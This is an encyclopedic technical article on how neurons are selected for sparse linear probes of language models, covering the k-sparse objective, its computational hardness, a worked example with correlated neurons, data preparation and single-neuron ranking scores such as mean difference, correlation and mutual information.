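# Neuron selection algorithms for sparse probing

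## What a sparse probe is and why choosing its neurons is hard

Sparse probing is a technique for finding where a neural network holds information about a concept, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a verb is in the past tense. A researcher trains a small classifier to recognise the concept from only a few of the numbers that the network computes internally. If the classifier works, those few numbers carry information about the concept.

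A sparse probe uses only a few neurons, which must be chosen from hundreds of thousands of candidates even in a small current language model. Selection algorithms range from sorting a list of averages to solving integer programs, and they can return quite different neurons for the same concept and the same data.

### Activations, neurons and concepts

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that each layer of the network revises. These numbers are called activations, and a neuron is one position in the list. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" more broadly for a single dimension of the output of any component, so a neuron count means little unless the component is specified.

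The two places that matter most for sparse probes are a layer's output and the feedforward neurons inside the layer. A layer's output is the list of numbers it passes to the next layer. In the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, this list has 768 neurons. Inside each layer, a small network expands the list to a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and compresses the result again. The feedforward neurons are the entries just after the nonlinear function. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 10,240 feedforward neurons each, or 348,160 in total. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) searches all of them at once for neurons that predict false answers.

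There is a theoretical reason to probe feedforward neurons rather than layer outputs. One could rotate the coordinates of the layer outputs and adjust the surrounding weights to match, leaving the model's behaviour essentially unchanged, so a concept need not line up with one coordinate and may be spread across hundreds. Feedforward neurons can't be freely rotated in this way because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, therefore probe feedforward neurons and see no reason to expect sparsity in layer outputs, quirks of training aside. Layer outputs can still show some sparsity. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found that two of BERT's 768 output neurons largely separate English past tense from present. Averaged over the grammatical properties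 of 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 held a reasonable share of the available information.

In probing, a concept is defined by its labels. The researcher collects examples, labels each one as having the concept or not, runs the text through the model and stores the activations. Gurnee and colleagues did this for more than 100 concepts, from the programming language of a source file to the occupation of a named person. The labeled examples limit what a probe can show. If the only negative examples for "politician" are random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will look like a neuron for politicians.

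### The k-sparse objective

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on stored activations while the network itself stays fixed. The usual choice is linear. It multiplies each activation $h_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a probability that the concept is present:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_j w_j h_j\right)}$$

An ordinary linear probe gives every neuron some weight. A k-sparse probe has at most k non-zero weights, and the neurons with those weights are called its support. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on a single neuron.

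Choosing the support is an optimization problem, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wrote down in this form. Let D be the set of all neurons, C a candidate subset, $h_C$ the activations of the neurons in C alone, and $\theta_C$ the weights of a probe fitted to those neurons. Then the best subset is

$$C^\star = \underset{C \subseteq D,\ |C| \le k}{\operatorname{argmax}} \ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta_C}\left(y^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\right)$$

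The sum is the log-likelihood, which is high when the probe assigns high probability to the correct label of each of the N examples. The task is to find the set of at most k neurons whose probe makes the correct labels most probable. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compute the sum on examples held out from fitting the weights, since a larger set of neurons can always match a smaller one on the data it was fitted to.

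The formula involves both finding C and fitting the weights, and finding C is the hard part. Fitting the weights for a given C is easy, because logistic regression has no local optima that aren't global, and a computer solves a ten-neuron case almost instantly.

### Why trying every set fails

For k = 1, one can fit a probe on every neuron. For k = 2, BERT's 768 output neurons form 294,528 pairs, which is still manageable. But they form about 2 × 10²² sets of ten, and testing them all at a million probes per second would take some 600 million years. The 348,160 feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B form about 7 × 10⁴⁸ sets of ten. If k is not fixed, BERT's neurons form 2⁷⁶⁸ possible sets. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) notes that this far exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

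Subset selection is NP-hard, so it probably has no fast general algorithm. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. NP includes many scheduling, packing and routing puzzles for which nobody has a fast general method. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no more quickly than some fixed power of the input size. A large number of possible subsets would not by itself make the problem hard. The number of routes between two cities is also astronomical, but navigation software finds the shortest one in milliseconds by exploiting structure in the problem.

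The hardness of choosing a sparse probe's neurons follows from a theorem in *Strong NP-Hardness for Sparse Optimization with Concave Penalty Functions* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2015), which covers logistic regression with a fixed penalty for every non-zero weight. Chen and colleagues also show that no fast algorithm for their problem can guarantee a solution within a certain distance of the optimum, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. A k-sparse probe caps the number of non-zero weights instead of penalizing them, but choosing its neurons is also hard, because a fast method for the capped problem could be run once for each value of k to solve the penalized one. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, as well as Antverg and Belinkov (2021) in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, instead cite *Computing Optimal Subsets* (Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues,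 2007) for the hardness of the problem, but that paper is about picking a preferred collection of items, which is a different problem from picking inputs for a classifier.

More is known about the related problem of sparse linear regression, where the target is a number and the error is a sum of squares. *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, this problem is intractable even if the algorithm may both use many more than k variables and fit the target only roughly, and even if some set of k variables is guaranteed to fit perfectly. Brute force over N variables takes on the order of Nᵏ steps. *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (Gupte and Vaikuntanathan, 2021) shows that from k = 4 upwards no algorithm does appreciably better on every input, if a popular conjecture holds about the difficulty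 of finding the lowest-weight group of k mutually connected points in a weighted network.

These results all concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast and correct on every dataset, but not methods that succeed on the data people actually have. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) presents integer optimization as a tractable way to solve the regression problem, which statisticians had widely dismissed as hopeless, and *Cost-Sensitive Best Subset Selection for Logistic Regression* (2023) reports reasonable running times for the logistic version at moderate sizes. Gurnee and colleagues prove that their choice of neurons is optimal for small k, once a quick filter has reduced the number of candidates.

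How hard a dataset is depends largely on how correlated its variables are. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan note that when the variables are close to independent, penalty methods such as the lasso run quickly and have good guarantees. When the variables are correlated, those guarantees no longer hold. Neurons are often strongly correlated, and the effect on selection is easiest to see in a case small enough to work out by hand.

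### Four neurons

Take four neurons, A, B, E and F, and a concept present in half of the examples. A neuron's mean difference is its average activation on examples with the concept minus its average on examples without it. The mean differences are 1.0 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.9 for E and 0 for F. Within each class (with or without the concept), every neuron's activation follows a bell curve with variance 1, A and B correlate at 0.9, E and F correlate at 0.9, and the pair A, B is independent of the pair E, F.

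For data like these there is an exact answer to how well a set of neurons can do. Cai and Liu (2011), in *A Direct Estimation Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis*, recall the classical result: with two equally common Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix, a linear rule is the best possible classifier, and its accuracy depends on one number, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the class means. Call it the separation. It is the squared distance between the two averages, measured in units of the noise and adjusted for correlation. For a single neuron with variance 1 it is the square of the mean difference. For two neurons with mean differences d₁ and d₂ and correlation r it is

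$$\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2r\,d_1 d_2}{1-r^2}$$

*On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) gives the lowest achievable error rate as Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the square root of the separation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this setting, the pair with the larger separation also has the higher expected likelihood, so the table's ranking of the pairs matches the k-sparse objective's.

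| Pair | Correlation | Separation | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.9 | 1.01 | 69% |
| A, E | 0 | 1.81 | 75% |
| A, F | 0 | 1.00 | 69% |
| B, E | 0 | 1.71 | 74% |
| B, F | 0 | 0.90 | 68% |
| E, F | 0.9 | 4.26 | 85% |

Neurons A and B have the two largest mean differences but make one of the worst pairs. A alone reaches 69%, and B adds only about a hundredth to the separation. The best pair by a wide margin contains F, which on its own does no better than chance.

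F helps because it cancels noise in E. If E responds to both the concept and sentence length, a high value of E may mean that the sentence has the concept or just that it is long. If F responds only to length, subtracting it removes most of this ambiguity. The combination E − 0.9F keeps the whole mean difference of 0.9, while its variance within each class falls from 1 to 0.19, so the squared mean difference divided by the variance is 0.81/0.19, or about 4.26. The best linear probe on the pair gives E a weight of about 4.7 and F a weight of about −4.3. The size of a weight is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a neuron responds to the concept, since F's weight is almost as large as E's even though F responds only to length.

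One rearrangement of the formula accounts for B and F together. The separation of a pair equals

$$d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2 - r\,d_1)^2}{1-r^2}$$

so a second neuron contributes to the extent that its mean difference departs from r·d₁, the value that its correlation with the first neuron would lead one to expect. Beside A, the expected value for B is 0.9 and the actual value is 0.95, which leaves almost nothing. Beside E, the expected value for F is 0.81 and the actual value is zero, a large departure. A mean difference of zero is informative when it ought not to have been zero.

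The same problem arises outside neural networks. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) illustrates it with a two-variable example, and Cai and Liu criticize classifiers on related grounds for keeping only the variables with large mean differences and ignoring the correlations.

The example also shows why the best set of neurons can't always be built by adding to the best smaller set. The best single neuron is A, but the best pair leaves A out. Antverg and Belinkov define an optimal ranking as an ordering of the neurons whose first k entries are the best set of size k, for every k, and add that finding one is NP-hard. No such ranking exists for these four neurons, so no method that outputs a single ranked list can guarantee the best set at every size.

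Many real activations are not bell-shaped, and the means and correlations have to be estimated from a finite sample, in which A and B could easily swap places.

### A good detector or a claim about location

Whether E and F are the right answer depends on the purpose of the probe. Guyon and Elisseeff distinguish choosing variables that are useful for building a predictor from finding all the relevant variables, and warn that a useful subset may exclude many relevant variables because they are redundant. In probing, the first goal corresponds to building a small, accurate detector, and the second to claiming where the network encodes a concept. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues similarly distinguish extrinsic probing, which shows that a property can be predicted from a representation, from intrinsic probing, which also shows which dimensions encode it.

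E and F are ideal for a two-input detector, where it doesn't matter that other neurons also carry the signal, but they are a poor guide to which neurons encode the concept. The pair omits A and B, each of which does better alone than E does, and includes F, whose activations have the same distribution with or without the concept. Raising k to three brings in A and lifts the accuracy to 87%. B still adds next to nothing, so a search for the sparsest good probe would still miss a neuron that is almost as informative as A. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method and recommend repeated pruning for enumerating all the important neurons.

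Whether F counts as part of the information's location depends on how location is defined. *RaSE* (2020) defines the minimal discriminative set as the smallest set of variables that loses no information about the class. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix, this is the set of variables with non-zero weight in the ideal linear rule. All four neurons belong to this set, including F, but a definition based on each neuron alone would exclude F. Claims about location therefore need to specify the definition used.

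A recent dispute over hallucination shows how much the two purposes can diverge. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained lasso probes on feedforward neurons to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question would be false. In six models, the probes needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand. The probe for Gemma 3 4B used about one in ten thousand and correctly classified 76.9% of answers to questions from the TriviaQA dataset, against 62.0% for a probe on equally many random neurons. The probes generally detected false answers well, but on questions about invented entities, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

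Cavus and colleagues repeated the exercise on Gemma 3 4B and again got good detectors, in one case from only eight neurons. Of the 22 neurons their probes selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons predict hallucination but are not its unique location, as with A and B. The correlations alone do not quite prove this, because E and F correlate at 0.9 and neither can replace the other. Distinguishing the two cases would require replacing a selected neuron with its correlated partner and refitting the probe.

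Even correctly identifying where a concept is encoded would not show whether the model uses it. Antverg and Belinkov found that the neurons that encode a grammatical property only partly overlap with those that affect the model's predictions about it. Cavus and colleagues tested whether Gemma uses their selected neurons by setting nine of them to zero. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they zeroed random neurons from the same layers.

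## Preparing activations, labels and data splits

Every selection algorithm starts from a table with one row per example, one column per neuron and a column of labels. How the researcher fills in this table can change which neurons the algorithm selects.

### Layer and component

Experiments partly support the theoretical case for probing feedforward neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best single neurons in each of four early layers of Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. The single neurons were more predictive of compound words such as "social security". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs. Sets of feedforward neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of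 coordinates from the feedforward network's compressed output. They picked units by their effect on the model's answer rather than with a probe, so the factor of 100 may not apply to sparse probing.

The activation of a feedforward neuron can be ambiguous. In models such as Llama, the nonlinear function's output is multiplied by a second number computed from the same input, and only the product goes on to the rest of the network, so the product is the sensible value to probe. Its negative values can matter. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" only when its activation is negative, both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

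Some researchers fit a separate probe for each layer and keep the best one, as Gurnee and colleagues do. Others put the activations from all layers into one table, which lets them rank neurons from different layers against each other but makes differences in scale between layers a serious problem.

### Tokens and pooling

A neuron has one activation per token, but a probe usually needs one per example. The simplest solution is to use the activation at a single token. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) use the last token of each prompt, where the model has processed all the preceding text. For facts about people, Gurnee and colleagues use only the surname, because a first name reveals too much about properties such as gender.

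When a concept applies to a whole passage, researchers pool each neuron's activations across the tokens, usually by taking the mean. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over the full text to probe for its language, and skipped the first 50 tokens of source files, which tend to contain licenses and other boilerplate. Averaging loses detail, so a neuron for French nouns and a neuron for French verbs both look like neurons for French. It also dilutes brief signals. A neuron that reaches 5 on one token in a hundred and stays at zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.05. Taking the maximum preserves the 5, but maxima tend to grow with the length of the text, so a probe may detect length instead of the concept.

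Gao and colleagues, in their work on hallucination, used a language model to mark the tokens that state the answer. They averaged each neuron over those tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response, which gave two rows per response. Only the answer rows of false responses count as positive examples. This discourages the probe from choosing neurons that are active during any answer, or during the whole response. (Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the paper's text here, because its printed formula swaps the labels of true and false answers.)

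### Class balance

In Gurnee and colleagues' datasets, the share of positive examples ranges from 11% to 50%. At 11%, a probe that always predicts the negative class is right 89% of the time, so they weight the classes equally in training and report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of positive examples it finds). Kantamneni and colleagues use the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

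Imbalance also makes neuron rankings noisier. With 1,000 examples split evenly, the standard error of a neuron's mean difference is about 0.06 of the neuron's standard deviation, but with 50 positives and 950 negatives it is about 0.15. Reweighting can't fix this, since it adds no information about the rare class.

Gao and colleagues balanced their classes when collecting the data. They sampled ten responses to each question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. This consistency filter makes the labels cleaner but excludes the borderline questions that a deployed detector would encounter, so they tested on single responses without it.

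### Scaling

Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten multiplies its mean difference by ten. In the four-neuron example, this would raise E's mean difference to 9, well above A's, though E would be no better at detecting the concept. The lasso has the same problem because it penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. A neuron with activations ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, so its penalty is a tenth as large. Separation doesn't change with the units, because it divides by the variance.

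The usual remedy is the z-score:

$$\tilde h_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron j over the training examples. After z-scoring, every neuron has mean 0 and variance 1 over those examples. Ranking z-scored neurons by absolute mean difference gives the same order as ranking them by absolute correlation with the label, since the two differ only by a constant factor on a given dataset.

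In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues recommend z-scoring before any neuron probing because the variance of neurons differs strikingly from layer to layer, which distorts linear probes in particular. The evidence comes from *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, where Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) trained a linear probe for parts of speech on the output neurons of every layer of BERT at once, first with raw activations and then with z-scores. BERT's last layer supplied the fewest top neurons with raw activations but was among the largest suppliers after z-scoring. In XLNet, the embedding layer went from supplying none to supplying the most. They call the experiment preliminary, but it is reason enough to doubt any claim about which layer holds a concept if that claim rests on raw activations.

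Z-scoring can also do harm. A neuron that barely varies may contain little except noise, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation makes that noise as large as other neurons' signals. This may have happened in the same experiments, where performance on word-similarity and analogy tasks fell suddenly in the last two layers of RoBERTa, which have very low variance. Sajjad, Alam and their colleagues also point out that a neuron's variance may indicate its importance to the model, in which case z-scoring discards that information. The loss might matter for a claim about what the model uses, though it hardly matters for a small detector.

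### Contribution scores

However, raw activations are also a poor measure of importance. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a feedforward neuron affects the rest of the model by adding a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. The neuron's effect therefore depends on the product of the two. In a model like Llama, one could make a neuron's activations ten times larger and its vector ten times shorter without changing the model's behavior.

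The CETT score ("cumulative errors of tail truncation") measures that product. It began as a way to make models more efficient to run. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) added up the outputs of all the weak neurons in a layer and divided the length of the sum by the length of the layer's whole feedforward output. In LLaMA-2 7B, leaving out the weakest 70% of neurons for each token gave a ratio of only 0.2 and reduced performance by about 1%.

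Gao and colleagues turned this into a score for a single neuron. If neuron j has activation $a_{j,t}$ at token t and output vector $w_j$, and the feedforward network's total output is $o_t$, then

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{|a_{j,t}|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert o_t\rVert}$$

A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 1. If the total output has length 10, the score is 0.1.

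Two neurons that add opposite vectors can both have high scores even though their contributions cancel, so Gao and colleagues overstate what the score measures when they describe it as the fraction of the information flow that comes from the neuron. The score also drops the sign of the activation, so it can't distinguish the "John" neuron's meaningful negative values from positive ones. All neurons in a layer share the score's denominator, so a neuron with a constant activation will still appear to respond to the concept if the layer's total output vector tends to be longer when the concept is present.

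Z-scoring CETT scores largely defeats their purpose, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the length of a neuron's output vector, which is constant. The choice of scaling therefore depends on whether the researcher wants a neuron's influence on the layer to count in the selection.

### Training, validation and test data

Choosing from hundreds of thousands of neurons makes it easy to find some that work by luck. Suppose that all 348,160 feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B were pure noise, and that a researcher had 200 labeled examples, half of them positive. A typical neuron's correlation with the label would be about 0.07 in absolute value or less. The largest of N such correlations over n examples, however, has an expected value of up to about

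$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(696{,}320)}{200}} \approx 0.37$$

This is an upper bound. For independent Gaussian noise, the typical maximum is about 0.33, and the neuron that reaches it still classifies about 64% of the 200 examples correctly. A probe on the ten best noise neurons would get about 84% on those examples, almost as good as E and F in the worked example, but 50% on new ones.

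The bound falls slowly with more data, reaching 0.037 at 20,000 examples. The standard protection is to divide the examples into three parts. The researcher fits the weights on training data, compares candidate sets of neurons and values of k on validation data, and reports the final probe's accuracy on test data not used in either step. Any earlier filtering that uses the labels, such as keeping only the neurons with the largest mean differences, must also exclude the test data.

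The third part is necessary because choosing on validation data also introduces a bias, though a much smaller one because there are fewer candidates. If ten useless probes make independent errors on 200 validation examples, the best will score about 55%. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore choose the method with the highest validation AUC and report its test AUC. They warn that picking the best of many probes by test score could make a useless method look like an improvement. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of selection methods is slightly vulnerable to this bias because it reports the highest out-of-sample score across layers, but the effect is probably small with datasets of thousands of examples.

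Validation can also use criteria besides the probe's accuracy. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of their lasso penalty to maximize the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the language model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The second term favors sets of neurons that can be suppressed with little loss of TriviaQA accuracy, so if suppressing the final set does little damage to the model's general abilities, that is partly a result of the selection rule.

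### Random neurons and control tasks

A test score above 50% on held-out data doesn't show that the selected neurons are special, because information about a concept is often spread so widely that almost any neurons can predict it. The natural comparison is a probe trained on the same number of random neurons. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, one random neuron had an average F1 score of 0.573, against 0.832 for the neuron with the largest mean difference. With eight neurons the scores were 0.755 and 0.890, so the advantage of selection roughly halved. Even the random neurons may have been more informative than average, since the researchers describe filtering each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences before training probes.

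Random sets of neurons vary, so drawing many is better than drawing one. They should also come from the same layers as the selected neurons. Otherwise the comparison may only show that some layers are more informative than others.

A different worry is that the probe has learned the labels by itself, with little help from what the network computes about the concept. A probe for parts of speech could succeed by recognizing individual words and memorizing that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving every distinct word a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Dog" might be labeled a verb in every sentence. Such labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

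$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Probes with nearly equal accuracy on the real task can differ greatly in selectivity.

The control should match the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Both measure selectivity with AUC instead of accuracy.

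Selecting neurons for a sparse probe is itself a way of fitting the labels, because there are so many possible sets to choose from. A fair control therefore repeats the whole selection on the random labels, with the same k, instead of reusing the neurons selected for the real task. Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes have too little capacity to memorize much, which is true of the weights but leaves out the selection step.

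Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probing method scored 74.48% on the control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations that identify each word precisely make any word-by-word labeling easier to learn, so a high control score may reflect the activations as much as the probe.

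## Ranking neurons one at a time

The simplest way to choose k neurons is to score each neuron without considering the others and keep the k with the highest scores. The researcher then fits an ordinary logistic-regression probe to those neurons. Guyon and Elisseeff class this kind of ranking as a filter because it runs before the classifier and doesn't depend on it. Sorting the scores once gives a candidate set for every k.

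### Mean difference and Probeless

The most common score is the mean difference. If P is the set of examples with the concept, N the set without it, and $h_{ij}$ the activation of neuron j on example i, then

$$d_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} h_{ij}$$

and the neurons with the largest $|d_j|$ come first. The absolute value is easy to lose. Gurnee and colleagues describe an absolute difference in their text but omit it from their formula, and Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, print a signed version too. Under the signed score, a neuron that the concept reliably switches off lands at the bottom of the list, although a probe could use it perfectly well with a negative weight.

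Mean-difference selection requires one pass of additions through the table. With 2,000 examples and the 348,160 feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B, this is about 700 million additions, which take a laptop about a second. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, the method took 0.29 seconds on average, compared with 0.26 seconds for picking neurons at random.

Some concepts have more than two values, such as grammatical case. For these, Antverg and Belinkov sum the differences over all pairs of labels, a method they call Probeless because no probe enters into the ranking:

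$$r_j = \sum_{z,\,z' \in Z} \left| q_j(z) - q_j(z') \right|$$

Z is the set of labels, and $q_j(z)$ is neuron j's mean activation on examples with label z. With two labels, this reduces to the absolute difference between the two means. The top neurons overlap considerably between languages. In a middle layer of multilingual BERT, 70 of the 100 highest-ranked output neurons for grammatical number were the same in Spanish and French, compared with 13 expected by chance.

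Because Probeless sums the differences between a neuron's means over all pairs of concept values, it can rank a neuron that responds to many values above one that detects a single value. Suppose a concept has ten values. A neuron whose mean is 1 for one value and 0 for the other nine differs on 9 pairs, while a neuron whose mean is 1 for five values and 0 for the other five differs on 25, so Probeless ranks the second far higher. To find detectors for individual values, a researcher can run a separate two-class ranking for each value.

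### Correlation, t and F

Mean difference ignores how much a neuron varies, so a few extreme activations can dominate it. For example, in a set of 1,000 examples, half of them with the concept, a neuron G might be 200 on five positive examples and zero on all the others. Its mean difference is 5 × 200 / 500 = 2, twice that of neuron A in the four-neuron example. But G is nearly worthless as a detector because it misses 495 of the 500 positive examples. A threshold on G classifies 50.5% of the examples correctly, compared with 69% for A.

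Pearson correlation with the label corrects for this by dividing by the neuron's standard deviation. For a binary label with a share p of positive examples,

$$r_j = \frac{d_j\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation over all examples. G's standard deviation is about 14.1, so its correlation is only 0.07, while A's is 0.45. Z-scoring sets every $\sigma_j$ to 1, which is why mean difference and correlation then give the same order.

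The t statistic, which researchers use to test whether two groups have different means, adds nothing to the ranking. In its standard form, which assumes equal variance in both classes, it is a function of the correlation and the number of examples n:

$$t_j = r_j\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r_j^2}}$$

*A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) notes that |t| and |r| rank neurons identically, since |t| rises whenever |r| does. The F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, equals t² when there are two groups. All three rank a neuron by $d_j^2$ divided by its variance within each class, which measures how well the neuron separates the classes on its own. The t statistic also gives a sense of scale. A's value is 15.8 and G's is 2.2. If all of Gemma's feedforward neurons were pure noise, more than 8,000 of them would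 still reach 2.2.

A second form of t gives each class its own variance. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, use this one:

$$t_j = \frac{\bar h_{jP} - \bar h_{jN}}{\sqrt{s_{jP}^2/|P| + s_{jN}^2/|N|}}$$

The bars denote class means and $s^2$ the sample variance in each class. The two forms agree when the classes are equally large, but they can differ when the concept is rare. With 50 positives and 950 negatives, a neuron with variance 9 on the positives and 1 on the negatives gets a standard t about 2.5 times as large as the second form. The standard t's variance estimate comes mostly from the negatives, so it understates how much the neuron varies on the positives. The second form is therefore the safer choice for rare concepts.

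Ranking neurons by correlation takes as much computation as ranking them by mean difference, up to a constant factor. In *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, Fan and Lv (2008) state that this computation is proportional to the number of examples times the number of variables. They also connect correlation ranking to ridge regression, which discourages large weights by penalizing the sum of their squares. As the penalty grows without limit, ranking variables by their regression weights gives the same order as ranking them by correlation. Ranking by correlation thus amounts to fitting all the neurons jointly under a penalty so large that the correlations among them no longer affect the ranking.

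It is less clear how much the correction for variance matters in practice. In the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, mean difference and the F statistic had the same average F1 score, both with one neuron and with eight. But they ranked neurons within one layer at a time, so differences in scale between layers couldn't affect the rankings, and they used the F statistic to rank only neurons that had already passed the mean-difference filter.

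A different kind of evidence favours correlation. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores for judging whether a concept describes a neuron. They took neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier, paired every neuron with every concept, and measured how well each score ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. Correlation reached 0.88 and mean difference 0.70, where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0. Their other tests keep the neuron fixed and change the labels, whereas sparse probing keeps the labels fixed and compares neurons. In one of these tests, they deleted half of the positive labels at random, and the mean difference fell noticeably for only 60% of neurons. For a rare concept, the mean over the remaining positives stays about the same, and the deleted positives, now counted as negatives,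 are too few to shift the mean of the negatives. A large mean difference therefore does not show that the labels cover everything the neuron responds to.

### Average precision and intersection over union

Other scores measure how well a neuron detects the concept. One is average precision, which Sajjad and colleagues trace to work by Suau and others in 2020. To compute it, one sorts the examples from highest to lowest activation, finds at each positive example the share of examples so far that are positive, and averages those shares. If three positives and three negatives come out in the order positive, negative, positive, positive, negative, negative, the shares are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.81. A neuron unrelated to the concept scores about the share of positives in the data. Only the order of the activations matters, so rescaling a neuron doesn't change its score,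 and a top activation of 200 has the same effect as one of 5. Average precision requires a sort for every neuron, plus a second pass with the signs reversed to catch neurons whose activation falls when the concept is present.

Intersection over union needs a threshold. If $\delta_j$ is a cut-off for neuron j, usually a fixed percentile of its activations, then

$$\text{IoU}_j = \frac{\#\{i : h_{ij} > \delta_j \text{ and } i \in P\}}{\#\{i : h_{ij} > \delta_j \text{ or } i \in P\}}$$

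Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, measures the overlap between the examples on which a neuron is active and those that have the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that it always ranks neurons in the same order as the F1 score of the thresholded neuron. Like average precision, it misses neurons whose activation falls when the concept is present.

The choice of percentile can limit how high a neuron scores. If half of the examples have the concept and the threshold keeps the top 10% of activations, even a perfect neuron is active on only a fifth of the positives and can't score above 0.2. A much worse neuron will tie with it if its top 10% of activations are all on positives. Setting the percentile to match the concept's share of the data removes this limit, but then each concept needs its own threshold.

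### Mutual information

Correlation detects only neurons whose average activation changes with the concept. Suppose a neuron H has activation near 0 when the concept is absent, and near 2 or −2, equally often, when it is present. Its activation determines the label, but its mean difference, correlation and t-statistic are all zero.

Mutual information finds H. It measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

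$$I(h_j; y) = \sum_{y} \int p(h_j, y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h_j, y)}{p(h_j)\,p(y)}\; dh_j$$

With two equally common labels, it runs from 0 bits for a neuron that is independent of the label to 1 bit for one that determines it. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, stresses that it responds to any relationship at all, including a change in variance with no change in mean. The scores of the three neurons on a balanced set of 1,000 examples show how far the choice of filter can decide the winner:

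| Neuron | Mean difference | Correlation | Average precision | IoU, top 10% | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (steady shift) | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.16 bits |
| G (rare bursts) | 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 bits |
| H (both extremes) | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1 bit |

Average precision and intersection over union give H substantial credit because half of its positive examples sit at the very top.

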